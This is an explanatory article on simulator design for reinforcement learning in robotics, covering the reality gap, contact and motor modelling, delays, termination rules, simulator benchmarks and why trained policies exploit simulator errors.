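# Simulator design in reinforcement learning for physical systems: the reality gap and the removal of exploits

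## What a simulator does in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that later actions score higher. Engineers use it to produce controllers for machines such as legged robots, robot arms and racing drones. Most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator, a program that computes the machine's next state, sensor readings and score from the current state and the chosen action.

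No simulator matches the real world exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation may do badly on the machine. Roboticists call the difference between the simulated and the real environment the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) count closing it among the most pressing challenges in robotics in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. This does not show how often the simulator limits a robot's performance, since weak hardware or a badly chosen score can limit it too.

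### A robot that learns to walk

In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot, the Booster T1, to walk in whatever direction a person commands with a joystick. Their method is ordinary enough to introduce the basic terms.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings at one instant that affects what happens next: the position and speed of each limb, the mass of the trunk, the friction of the floor, a shove from the side. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot senses. On the T1, the observation consists of 47 numbers: the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the trunk's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the joystick command, the previous action, and a clock signal that sets the stepping rhythm.

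The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns an observation into an *action*. Fifty times a second it outputs twelve numbers, one per joint, each of which is added to that joint's default angle to give a target angle. A simple conventional controller in the motor then drives the joint toward the target with a torque proportional to the remaining distance, minus a damping term proportional to the joint's speed.

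Each step receives a *reward*, a single number that Wang and colleagues build from 22 weighted terms. Matching the commanded forward speed has a weight of 1, and lifting a foot at the time set by the clock has a weight of 3. Tilting the trunk, slipping, jerky commands and high torque reduce the reward.

An *episode* is one run of the task, and on the T1 it lasts at most 1,500 steps, or 30 seconds. It ends early if the trunk sinks too low or moves too fast, because the policy learns little about walking while the robot lies on the floor. Such rules are called *termination conditions*. If most steps have a negative total reward, a policy can improve its total for the episode by falling over at once to end it, so Wang and colleagues set any negative step total to zero.

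The recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards is a *rollout*. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

```
return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …
```

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that a discount factor γ of 0.97 was helpful for simple walking. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

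### One step of the training loop

Suppose the simulated T1 is in mid-stride. The policy receives the 47 numbers and outputs twelve joint offsets. The simulator converts these into torques, calculates the forces between the feet and the ground, and advances the body by a fiftieth of a second. It then uses the new state to compute the reward and the next sensor readings, adding noise to the readings. Finally, it checks the termination conditions and, if one is met, resets the robot to a new starting state.

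Many copies of the robot go through this loop in parallel to produce a batch of rollouts, which a learning algorithm then uses to update the policy. Wang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice for this kind of work. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each state under the current policy. If an action led to a higher return than the critic estimated, PPO makes that action more likely, and if the return was lower, it makes the action less likely. PPO also limits the size of each update so that one lucky batch doesn't change the policy too much. The copies then collect new rollouts with the updated policy.

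| Quantity | In the simulator | On the real T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles and speeds | Read from the state, plus noise | Motor feedback |
| Trunk rotation and direction of gravity | Read from the state, plus noise | Inertial measurement unit |
| Trunk speed and height, body mass, pushes | Known exactly; used by the critic or the reward | Absent from the policy's observation |
| Next state | The physics engine computes it | The world produces it |
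| Return to the start after a fall | The program overwrites the state | Somebody picks the robot up |

The third row matters because the largest part of the T1's task is to match a commanded speed, but the observation does not include the speed of the trunk. The reward code reads that speed from the simulator. Training on the physical robot with the same reward would require measuring or estimating it some other way. The critic also receives 13 numbers that the policy does not, which is harmless because the robot doesn't use the critic to walk.

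Physics is therefore only part of the program. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, Liu uses "simulator" only for the physics and calls the surrounding code for tasks, rewards and resets a "framework". In its wider sense, "simulator" covers both, and errors in either can spoil a policy.

### Why training seldom starts on the machine

Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that a stable two-legged gait requires tens of millions of interactions, which they equate with months of continuous operation. That seems somewhat high for a robot like the T1, since at fifty decisions a second, ten million interactions take 56 hours and a hundred million take 23 days. But a robot that is learning to walk spends much of its time falling. Each fall wears or breaks something, and a person has to watch throughout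 and stand the robot up again. Few projects get their reward right on the first attempt, so the training has to be repeated. Bao and colleagues add that the disturbances a robot most needs to survive are rare in ordinary operation, whereas a simulator can shove the robot every few seconds.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours on hardware before it could navigate without collisions. Jakobi also complained about flat batteries, breakdowns, and the difficulty of getting the robot back to its starting place without a human.

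Simulation shortens training mostly by running many copies of the environment at once. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reports that 800 parallel environments on one workstation completed 12 simulated days of training in about 5.8 hours, roughly fifty times faster than a single real robot could have gathered the same experience. This is slow by current standards. The policy sits on top of a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next movements, and the paper reports that fully learned controllers train faster in elapsed time. Seo and colleagues trained humanoid walking in 15 minutes on one graphics card, using thousands of environments. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, the manufacturer Figure claims years of simulated experience in a few hours, though it is describing its own product.

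Speed matters because engineers rarely train a policy only once. Seo and colleagues describe how a team trains a policy, runs it on the robot, finds an error in the simulator, corrects it and trains again, until the policy is reliable. If a training run takes 15 minutes, the team can make many corrections in a day.

Fast simulation has also shaped the algorithms. PPO discards each batch of rollouts after using it, which is acceptable only while generating new ones takes almost no compute. In *FLASHSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming wasteful as robots acquire more joints and contact physics takes more compute to simulate. Their alternative keeps up to ten million past steps for reuse and cut the training time for humanoid walking from hours to minutes.

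Training on hardware is possible in some cases. The article *Real-World Training on the Double* reports that Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine at UC Berkeley trained a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes in the real world. Hardware training is easier with a quadruped because it stands up unaided and has a shorter distance to fall than a humanoid.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

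The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. Aljalbout and colleagues use a version that consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the next state from the current state and action, a reward function R, a set of observations Z, a sensor model O that gives the observation from the state, and the discount factor γ. "Partially observable" means that the policy must act on past and present observations, without access to the state itself.

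A simulator and the real world are two such processes, with different T and different O. Aljalbout and colleagues define the main parts of the reality gap as the average disagreement between them:

```
dynamics gap   = average over real (s, a) of  D( T_sim(·|s,a) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) )
perception gap = average over real s of       D( O_sim(·|s)   ‖ O_real(·|s)   )
```

D is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. These formulas combine the gap's many causes, from friction to battery voltage. They also average over the states and actions that occur in reality, so a simulator could have a small measured gap and still be badly wrong in a posture that no real robot has yet adopted.

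The performance gap concerns one particular policy π. Let J_sim(π) be its expected return in simulation and J_real(π) its expected return on the machine. Then

```
performance gap(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |
```

The phrase "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, in which researchers develop controllers by selection and mutation. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, realistic noise and doubled noise. By their own scoring, simulated behaviour matched real behaviour most closely with realistic noise. Later papers in that field, such as *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), often use the phrase for the difference in performance between simulation and reality, so its meaning varies among older papers.

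The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. If a simulated floor has too much grip, a robot that stands still will score about the same on the real floor, but one that sprints and turns sharply will slip. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report an example from their own work with a four-legged robot. The score of the gait that did best in simulation differed by more than 100% between simulation and the robot. They reduced the difference to below 10%, for gaits that still performed well, without changing the simulator's physics. To do this, they selected gaits for both a good score and good predicted transfer, using predictions learned from tests on the robot.

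Jakobi argued that a simulation needs to be accurate only in the respects the controller relies on. The designer can therefore model a few interactions reasonably well and vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so that no controller can score reliably by depending on the rest. Jakobi tested this with two deliberately crude simulators. Controllers evolved in one performed a simple memory task on a real wheeled robot, and those evolved in the other steered a camera-equipped robot toward a triangle and away from a square under very noisy conditions. The tasks were small, and Jakobi admits that it can be hard to spot which features of a simulation have no counterpart in reality, but the results show that transfer does not require a faithful copy. Aljalbout and colleagues agree that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary.

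An engineer wants a high J_real, so a small performance gap is a poor goal on its own. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising the gap, but a policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality would satisfy that objective perfectly. The gap is useful for judging how far to trust the simulated score as a forecast, because J_real can be no lower than J_sim minus the gap. Jakobi used a simpler test, in which a controller has crossed the reality gap if it does its job on the real robot.

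### Replica or test bed

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher Nan Jiang, distinguishes two kinds of simulator. A "digital twin" is meant to replicate one real system closely enough that a policy trained in it can be used on that system. A "vibe simulator" captures only the essentials, and is used to test whether a whole procedure of data collection, learning and evaluation works before anyone tries it on the real system with real data. The policy trained in a vibe simulator is never used on the real system.

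Jiang noticed the difference while discussing a project to optimise a wireless network. Jiang suggested building a simulator first, but a collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a vast research project in itself. They eventually realised that the collaborator had a twin in mind and Jiang a rough sandbox. Had they not noticed, the project could easily have skipped a useful sandbox that was easy to build because a twin was infeasible.

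The opposite mistake is to allow an algorithm the freedoms of a twin in a test bed, which is harder to notice because it produces good results. A team uses a twin to escape the limits of the real system, for example by running millions of trials when the real operator would permit none, but a test bed has to reproduce those limits. If the real network will provide only passive logs of past operation, the success of an algorithm that explores freely in the test bed is no evidence that it would work on the network. Jiang traces an old dispute to the same confusion. The algorithm Go-Explore solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* partly by resetting the game to positions it had reached before, and critics asked whether that was cheating. In Jiang's view, the answer depends on the application. Resets are legitimate if an accurate simulator will train the final policy, but not if the algorithm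 must eventually learn on a real system that can't be reset.

Jiang's scheme requires near-perfect fidelity for the first role, which seems too strict. The simulator used for the T1 robot estimates contact forces so poorly that Wang and colleagues use a foot's height instead to judge whether it has lifted. It also cannot represent the closed linkages in the robot's ankles, so they trained with a simplified ankle and translated the commands on the robot. They randomly varied masses, friction and delays during training. The resulting policy ran on the physical T1 with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer, and it walked on grass, on stone paths and up a 10-degree slope. These demonstrations don't include a count of falls, but they show that a fairly inaccurate simulator can fill the first role. Jiang's two roles differ in whether the final policy learns from simulated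 or real data, and the fidelity needed depends on how much error that policy can tolerate.

Wang and colleagues also use simulators for a third purpose, which is to test a trained policy. Before putting the policy on the robot, they run it without further training in two other simulators, MuJoCo and Webots, whose physics differs from that of the training simulator. A policy that depends on a quirk of the training simulator may then fail in these tests, before it can damage the robot.

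## What has to be specified to simulate a real task

Two simulators can predict different behavior for the same robot because their designers made different decisions about what to model. Designers have to specify how the robot's body responds to forces, what happens when it touches something, how its motors carry out commands, and what readings its sensors produce. For the task, they also have to specify where an episode starts, what ends it, and how any people nearby behave.

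For a robot made of rigid parts, most of the physics fits into one equation, which Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write as

```
M(q) q̈ + b(q, q̇) = u + Jᵀ f
```

Here q lists the joint angles and the position of the trunk, and the dots mark rates of change. M describes the robot's mass and its distribution, b covers gravity and the effects of rotation, u is the motor torques, f is the contact forces, and Jᵀ converts those forces into their effect on the joints. At each time step the simulator solves for the acceleration q̈, uses it to update the speeds, and uses the new speeds to update the positions. Without contact, this calculation takes a few microseconds for a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). Most of the difficulty comes from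 the contact forces f and the motor torques u.

### Bodies and geometry

Most simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid and its joints as ideal. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real links bend and vibrate under load, and that real joints have damping, springiness and slack, which change as the parts wear and warm up. Design files describe the robot as drawn, without its manufacturing tolerances. A policy trained on the ideal version may overshoot because a mass is wrong, or set off vibrations that the simulator could not produce. Measuring the machine can correct a wrong mass fairly easily, but effects missing from the equations are harder to recover.

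Simulators also simplify shapes. To check quickly whether two objects touch, they replace detailed surfaces with boxes, spheres or other convex shapes, which have no hollows. A single convex shape around a mug fills in both the cup and the handle, so a simulated finger can't hook the handle and a policy can't learn to lift the mug that way. A simulator designer can split the mug into several convex pieces, or use the full surface if the physics engine supports it, but either option takes more computation. In *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues advise checking whether a task needs this detail before adding it.

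Even with a detailed surface, a simulator can still get contacts wrong. It has to choose the points at which the objects touch and the direction in which they push each other apart, and near a sharp edge the choice is ambiguous. Beker and colleagues cite Erleben's comparison of eight methods for making this choice, none of which gave correct results in every test. An error in the choice leads to errors in the contact forces, even if the force calculation itself is accurate.

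### Contact and friction

A floor holds up a foot because atoms repel each other at short range, and the foot grips because microscopic bumps on the two surfaces catch and deform. Beker and colleagues point out that simulating these processes directly is intractable at the scale of a robot. Contact models reproduce only their visible effects, which are that surfaces don't pass through each other and that sliding uses up energy. For rigid bodies, the standard laws are

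```
f_n ≥ 0,   gap ≥ 0,   f_n × gap = 0      the floor pushes only where the foot touches it
|f_t| ≤ μ f_n                            friction has an upper limit
|f_t| = μ f_n, against the motion        when the foot slides
```

where f_n is the force perpendicular to the floor, f_t is the friction force along it, and μ is the friction coefficient. If a foot carries 300 newtons and μ is 0.6, friction can resist a sideways push of up to 180 newtons. Beyond that the foot slides.

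These laws are hard to compute with because, as Le Lidec and colleagues explain, they don't give the force as a function of position or speed. A foot that just touches the floor may carry nothing or the robot's whole weight, and the friction on a foot at rest may take any value up to the limit. Since a change at one foot alters the load on the others, the simulator has to find the forces at all the contacts together, while also determining which contacts stick, slide or separate. Beker and colleagues say that no known algorithm solves the exact problem in polynomial time, so the computing time may become impractically long as contacts are added. The solution may also not be unique, since a motionless table with four rigid legs can share its weight among them in many ways.

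Simulator authors therefore alter the laws of physics, commonly by letting objects touch only at isolated points. A real fingertip flattens against an object and presses over an area, which lets it resist twisting, whereas a single point with ordinary friction can't. Some engines offer an alternative, such as Drake's "hydroelastic" model, which represents contact as a field of pressure.

Simulators can also simplify the friction limit. In three dimensions, the forces that satisfy |f_t| ≤ μ f_n form a cone, and its curved surface makes the equations nonlinear. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments* (2026) describes how Anitescu and Potra replaced the cone with a many-sided pyramid in 1997, which leaves a linear problem that is easier to solve. However, the pyramid makes the friction limit depend on direction. If a four-sided pyramid sits inside the cone with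 its edges along the x and y axes, the limit on the diagonal is only 71% of the correct value. *CLASH* (2026) notes that the friction force may also point somewhat to one side of the line of sliding.

Most current simulators keep the round cone but drop a term from the exact equations, which lets standard optimisation methods solve the problem quickly and reliably. The missing term allows an object to slide along a surface without leaving it. Without the term, a sliding object rises until the gap beneath it equals the product of μ, its sliding speed and the time step. At μ = 0.5, a speed of one metre per second and a time step of two milliseconds, it hovers a millimetre above the floor while friction continues to act on it. This is probably harmless for a walking robot but matters more for one sliding a peg into a tight hole.

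A simulator can also soften contacts. In a spring-damper model, the surfaces overlap slightly and the force grows with the depth and speed of the overlap, so the simulator can calculate it directly. With a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, a 30-kilogram robot sinks about a centimetre into the floor. A stiffer spring reduces the overlap but needs shorter time steps to remain stable. Friction can be softened in a similar way, by making the force proportional to the sliding speed. Since that force is zero at zero speed, an object in a gripper has to creep downwards to generate the friction that supports its weight.

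Even a simulator with hard contacts lets objects overlap to some extent, because it checks for contact only once per time step. Removing the overlap in one step can throw the objects apart and make them jitter, so the engines ODE and Bullet let the user set the fraction to remove at each step. Beker and colleagues describe such corrections as engineered for pragmatic reasons and justified empirically. A badly chosen correction can also add energy that a policy may learn to exploit.

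Le Lidec and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by rebuilding the main contact solvers on one common code base, so that other differences between simulators couldn't affect the comparison. They concluded that some common approximations "can severely widen the reality gap". But poor contact forces don't always prevent a policy from working on a real robot, since the T1 humanoid walked outdoors after training with contact forces too poor to use in its reward. Brown and colleagues consider accurate contact especially important for manipulation, where a small error in friction can decide whether an object stays in the hand. *CLASH* argues that modern engines usually predict the state after an impact well enough to be useful, and that real data can correct the remaining error.

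### Motors and their controllers

Most simulators model a motor as producing torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. A real motor takes time to build up current and accelerate its own moving parts, so its torque lags behind the command. It may not respond at all to very small commands. If the motor drives the joint through gears, it also has to turn through the slack between the teeth, called backlash, each time it reverses before the joint moves. When a policy keeps the robot balanced with many small reversals, the motor spends much of its time in this slack, which can give the robot a tremor that never appeared in training.

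Simulators also commonly omit the battery. The torque available from a motor scales with the supply voltage, which falls when the motors draw a heavy current. The voltage also depends on the battery's temperature, age and recent use, which is why, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, few simulators model it. Ordinary walking may leave enough torque in reserve for the voltage drop not to matter. But a jump uses nearly all the available torque, and if every joint pushes hard at once, the voltage drops and reduces that torque. A policy trained at constant voltage will command a take-off that the motors can't deliver.

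A policy's commands usually pass through other software before they reach the motor. The controller that turns target angles into torques is often the manufacturer's firmware, which the user can't read or change. It may contain filters that smooth commands to prevent resonance, limits on how fast a command can change, and protective cut-offs on current. The power electronics then round off the commands and delay them by hundreds of microseconds more. If the simulator leaves out a smoothing filter, a policy can learn to send sharp, rapid corrections that work well in training, but the real robot will carry out each one more weakly and later.

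*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017) describes a task in which the modelling of control seems to have mattered more than the detail of the physics. A Baxter, a fairly cheap two-armed robot, had to hold a tool loosely in its gripper and swing it to a chosen angle. The policy controlled the arm's acceleration and the opening of the fingers, which adjusted the friction on the tool. Policies trained in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator with detailed physics but nearly ideal control, failed completely on the robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it.

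Antonova and Cruciani then wrote a simpler simulator that modelled the gripper and tool as two links moving in a plane. They added noise of up to 10% to the friction, random delays of up to 10% to the actions, and noisy responses to commands for acceleration and finger movement. The resulting policy reached the target angle in about 93% of 30 trials with the tool whose friction they had estimated, and in about 83% of 30 with a tool of another material. They attribute V-REP's failure to its simplified control. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the simple simulator also had noisy friction and was built for this one task. Even so, it shows that a crude simulator can do better than a detailed one if it includes the errors that matter for the task.

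### Sensors and noise

Simulators differ widely in how realistically they model cameras. Some trace rays of light and produce nearly photographic images, while others use an ideal pinhole camera with no lens flare, colour fringing or distortion from the shutter. A policy trained on the simpler images may fail to recognise the same object through a real lens. Simulated depth cameras usually return the exact distance to every surface, whereas real ones lose parts of the image at the edges of objects and in strong ambient light. Depth images still tend to transfer better than colour images, so giving the policy a sensor that is easier to simulate can reduce the gap. The T1's walking policy avoids the problem by using no camera.

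A simulator typically models the remaining error by adding independent random noise of fixed size to each reading. If a policy averages 25 such readings, the error shrinks to a fifth. But real errors often persist from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces them little. For example, the orientation estimate from a motion sensor drifts, and a satellite position can stay metres off while the signal reflects from a building. A policy trained with independent noise can learn to rely on averages that will be inaccurate on the real machine.

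### Timing and delay

A simulator can pause the simulated world while the policy computes the next action. On a real robot, readings take time to reach the computer, the policy takes time to run, and commands take time to reach the motors. Messages also get lost, and many robots slow to a safe stop after a long interruption. Simulators almost never include this behavior.

Suppose that a policy runs at 50 Hz, so it reads the sensors and issues a command every 20 milliseconds. On the real robot, 40 milliseconds pass between a reading and the torque that responds to it, but the simulator applies the torque immediately. If a joint is turning at 5 radians per second when the policy detects an error, it travels

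```
5 rad/s × 0.040 s = 0.2 rad  (about 11 degrees)
```

before the correction arrives. If the joint is a knee and the shin below it is 40 centimetres long, the foot moves about 8 centimetres. The policy meanwhile takes further readings that don't yet show the effect of its first correction, and responds by correcting again. When the delayed commands arrive, the joint overshoots. The policy then corrects in the other direction, again too late, and the leg may begin to oscillate.

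Adding a fixed delay to a simulator is easy, because the program only has to hold each command in a queue for two steps. The policy then needs to account for the commands still in the queue. The T1's observation includes its previous action, which would cover one of the two. Finding the right delay is harder, because an engineer has to measure it on the robot and it may vary from moment to moment.

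### Rewards, starting states and resets

A simulator holds the exact state of everything in it, and a task designer can use all of it. If the reward depends on information the real robot lacks, as the T1's reward depends on trunk speed, it is hard to compare the robot's return with its return in simulation. The problem is worse for controllers that plan by predicting the reward of possible actions as they run, because they stop working if the reward depends on something the robot can't measure, such as the exact forces in a collision.

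Using a measurement in place of the true value introduces errors. In the Baxter experiment, a vision system tracked the angle of the tool. Antonova and Cruciani saw its estimate place the tool at the target and then change, so the policy had to move the tool again. They thought tracking errors were the likely reason some trials drifted from the target after reaching it. In their simulator the angle was exact, so a policy received a bonus for stopping at the target only if it had actually stopped there.

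A simulator can start an episode in a state that no real robot could arrange, such as with a cup upright between the robot's fingers or a ball moving at exactly two metres per second. If every training episode starts with the cup well placed, the policy gets no practice with a cup that has tipped over or lies at the edge of the table, and it may fail when it encounters one. Randomizing the starting state doesn't fully solve this, because it can produce states that never occur in the real task and miss ones that often do. For a robot that puts away one cup after another, the realistic starting state is whatever its last attempt left behind, even if that attempt failed.

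Safety systems belong in the task definition too. A laboratory may use a virtual wall to keep the arm out of part of the workspace. If the simulator doesn't include that wall, the policy will behave unpredictably when the arm reaches it.

### Termination conditions

The rules that end an episode can affect how easily a robot learns. In the standard simulated humanoid task, the goal is to move forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if the torso drops below a set height. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way* that this height rule saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot could walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the floor, and the penalties for wasted energy would count against the earlier good steps.

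Batra and colleagues removed the height rule to see what would happen. Their algorithm, introduced in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combines PPO with a search for many different ways of moving. The search sorted gaits by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground, with the aim of finding gaits across the whole range from zero to one. The researchers assumed that values near zero were impossible, since a walking robot has to put its feet down. Without the height rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

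The height rule had therefore served a third purpose that nobody had written down: it required the robot to travel on its feet. The reward was only for forward movement. The result shows that an engineer who changes a termination rule to speed up training can also change what counts as a solution. Batra and colleagues were deliberately looking for unusual gaits, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training would find this one, and they didn't try it on a physical robot. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a search for gaits for a six-legged robot produced one where the robot flipped upside down and moved without its feet touching the ground.

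A strict termination rule also has a drawback. If every episode ends as soon as the robot falls, the policy is never trained with the robot lying on the floor. After a real fall, it keeps sending commands in that unfamiliar position unless someone switches it off.

### People nearby

Simulated people usually follow fixed paths and have a few simple reactions, while real people hesitate, change their minds, and behave differently once they notice the robot. This difference is most dangerous when the simulated reaction helps the robot. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot can learn that the quickest route is straight towards them. Recorded walking paths are no safer, because they don't react to the robot at all. Traffic laws and other rules about people must be specified separately, because accurate physics won't produce them.

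### Fidelity and speed

Greater accuracy usually takes more computation. Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in each simulated second, and more detailed shapes and more exact contact calculations slow down every step. The usual way to keep training fast has been to run the simulation on graphics processors (GPUs). Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) show humanoids trained to dance in thousands of parallel environments on a single GPU, using their open-source framework *mjlab*.

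Speed figures from different developers are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the developers' paper on a widely used framework, reports environment steps per second for simulation and learning together, on three machines with different GPUs and processors. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) timed the physics alone, for seven simulators on the same desktop computer. In one test scene, a stack of 27 cubes dropped to the floor, and in the other, a robot arm moved at random. Each simulator ran as many copies of each scene as it could support.

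They also compared the simulators with a real experiment, in which a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide. They recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds, repeated this 16 times, and calculated how far, on average, the simulated cubes would have to move to match the real ones.

| Simulator | Distance from the real result | Steps per second, falling cubes | Steps per second, robot arm |
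|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.5 cm | 74,000 | 149,000 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.4 cm | 30 | 135,000 |
| MJX | 4.0 cm | 5,300 | 1.9 million |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.2 cm | 166,000 | 3.5 million |
| Genesis | 4.8 cm | 22,000 | 11.1 million |
| Isaac Lab | 5.4 cm | 472,000 | 1.9 million |
| Madrona | 212 cm | 481,000 | Not supported |

With a time step of a hundredth of a second, Genesis simulated about 31 hours of arm movement per second of computing. It was roughly 500 times slower with a scene of falling cubes. The cubes pile up against each other and the floor, while the arm mostly moves through empty air, so contact is a likely reason for much of the difference, though the scenes differ in other ways too. A speed measured on a free-moving arm therefore gives little idea of how long it will take to train a robot to sort parts in a bin.

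Madrona fits the idea of a trade-off between speed and accuracy, since it was the fastest with the cubes and by far the least accurate. Its simulated friction was too weak to stop the cubes, which slid about two metres too far. The other results fit less well. Isaac Lab ran almost as fast as Madrona and came within 5.4 centimetres. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill both use the PhysX engine, yet their errors differ by a factor of two and their speeds with the cubes by a factor of six, so the settings and surrounding software evidently matter as well as the engine. The benchmark covers one collision on one computer and includes no estimate of how far apart two sets of real trials would be, so a difference of a centimetre or two is hard to interpret.

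Zhang and colleagues also found that identical starting conditions don't always give identical results. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies of the same collision within one run ended up between four and five centimetres apart on average, even with all deliberate randomness switched off. GPUs may add numbers in a different order in each copy, and the resulting rounding differences grow with every contact. MJX and Genesis gave the same result every time, which makes it easier for an engineer to replay a suspicious rollout and find out what went wrong.

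Brown and colleagues warn that a simulator's popularity doesn't show that it is accurate, since researchers may choose one because it is fast or easy to set up. That can be sensible. A team that plans to vary friction widely during training gains little from an exact contact model with one fixed friction value, but may gain a lot from running ten times as many episodes.

### Why the work is hard to automate

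Software can already do some of this work, such as importing a robot's dimensions from design files, reconstructing a room from photographs, and adjusting friction or mass until simulated motion matches recorded motion. Aljalbout and colleagues report that recent methods can also infer from video how a drawer or door moves, though the result still differs considerably from the real motion. Good values take effort to obtain even for simple objects. Zhang and colleagues had a professional laboratory measure the friction and bounce of their ball, ramp and cubes, and still treated the results as approximate.

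Much of the rest of the specification depends on knowing what the task requires. Antonova and Cruciani could restrict the Baxter's arm to one plane because they knew the tool could reach its target by moving only within that plane. They also suggest that robotics is comparatively easy, since an experienced roboticist can often guess which part of a simulator is wrong and test the guess on the robot the same day. In education, they say, models of how students learn may do little better than chance on real data, and it isn't clear which part of a model is at fault.

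Someone has to watch a simulated robot, recognise that it is doing the wrong thing, and work out which rule is missing, because recorded data can't supply a requirement that nobody has stated. Measurements of a humanoid's joints and the floor would have made Batra and colleagues' simulator more accurate, but they wouldn't have shown that the robot was supposed to stay on its feet.

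## Why training finds the simulator's errors

Training adjusts a policy to raise its simulated return, J_sim. That return has two parts:

```
J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + [ J_sim(π) − J_real(π) ]
```

The first term is the real return, and the term in brackets is what the simulator's errors add or subtract. A change to the policy can raise J_sim by raising either term, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish between them. Early in training, most of the gain is probably real, because a robot that can't yet stand has a lot of room to improve. Once the robot walks well, further real improvement gets harder, and a simulator fault that gives it a push it wouldn't get in reality becomes a comparatively easy way to raise J_sim.

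### Accurate on average

Engineers usually judge a simulator by its average error in predicting recorded data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that this is the wrong measure, because the trained policy doesn't visit the same states that appear in the recordings.

Suppose a simulator is nearly perfect, except that it shoves the robot's body forward when the left toe drags at a certain angle. If the toe drags that way in one of every thousand time steps in the recordings, the simulator's average error is tiny. But a policy trained in this simulator can learn to drag the toe every time the left foot swings forward. At one swing per second and fifty decisions per second, toe drags then make up 2% of the policy's time steps, twenty times their share of the recordings.

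Dann and colleagues tested simulators of five standard control tasks, starting from data with too few examples of sensitive states, those where the motion changes sharply (such as at ground contacts and joint limits). They compared ordinary fitting with their own method, which searches for the states where predictions are worst and collects more data there. For a pendulum, ordinary fitting gave a lower average error (0.055 against 0.076) but a much higher error in the sensitive states (0.178 against 0.081). Their method did better on both measures in the other four tasks, so choosing by average error would have given the wrong simulator only for the pendulum.

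In another experiment, policies trained entirely inside simulators fitted the ordinary way failed in three of four tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted by the new method came close to the best possible return in all four. The "real" environment was itself a simulator. The two methods also gathered different data, so the result doesn't show how much the fitting target alone mattered.

### Picking the best of many policies

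A trained policy's simulated score can be too high even if the simulator has no fault as easy to exploit as the dragging toe. Suppose an engineer has a number of policies, each of which would score 100 on the real machine. The simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10, so it favours no policy on average. The engineer picks the policy with the highest simulated score.

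| Policies compared | Expected score of the best | Its true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | 100 |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their calculation that the top score among ten equally good policies overstates that policy's value by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Since the policies are equally good, the excess comes entirely from selection. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) makes this point about a similar case. The bias is largest when the policies are equally good. If one policy is far better than the rest, the engineer will nearly always pick it, and its score is right on average.

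The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an error in the estimate and that the choice itself may be sound. In its example, an engineer expects 132 from the chosen policy and gets 100, but no other policy would have done better.

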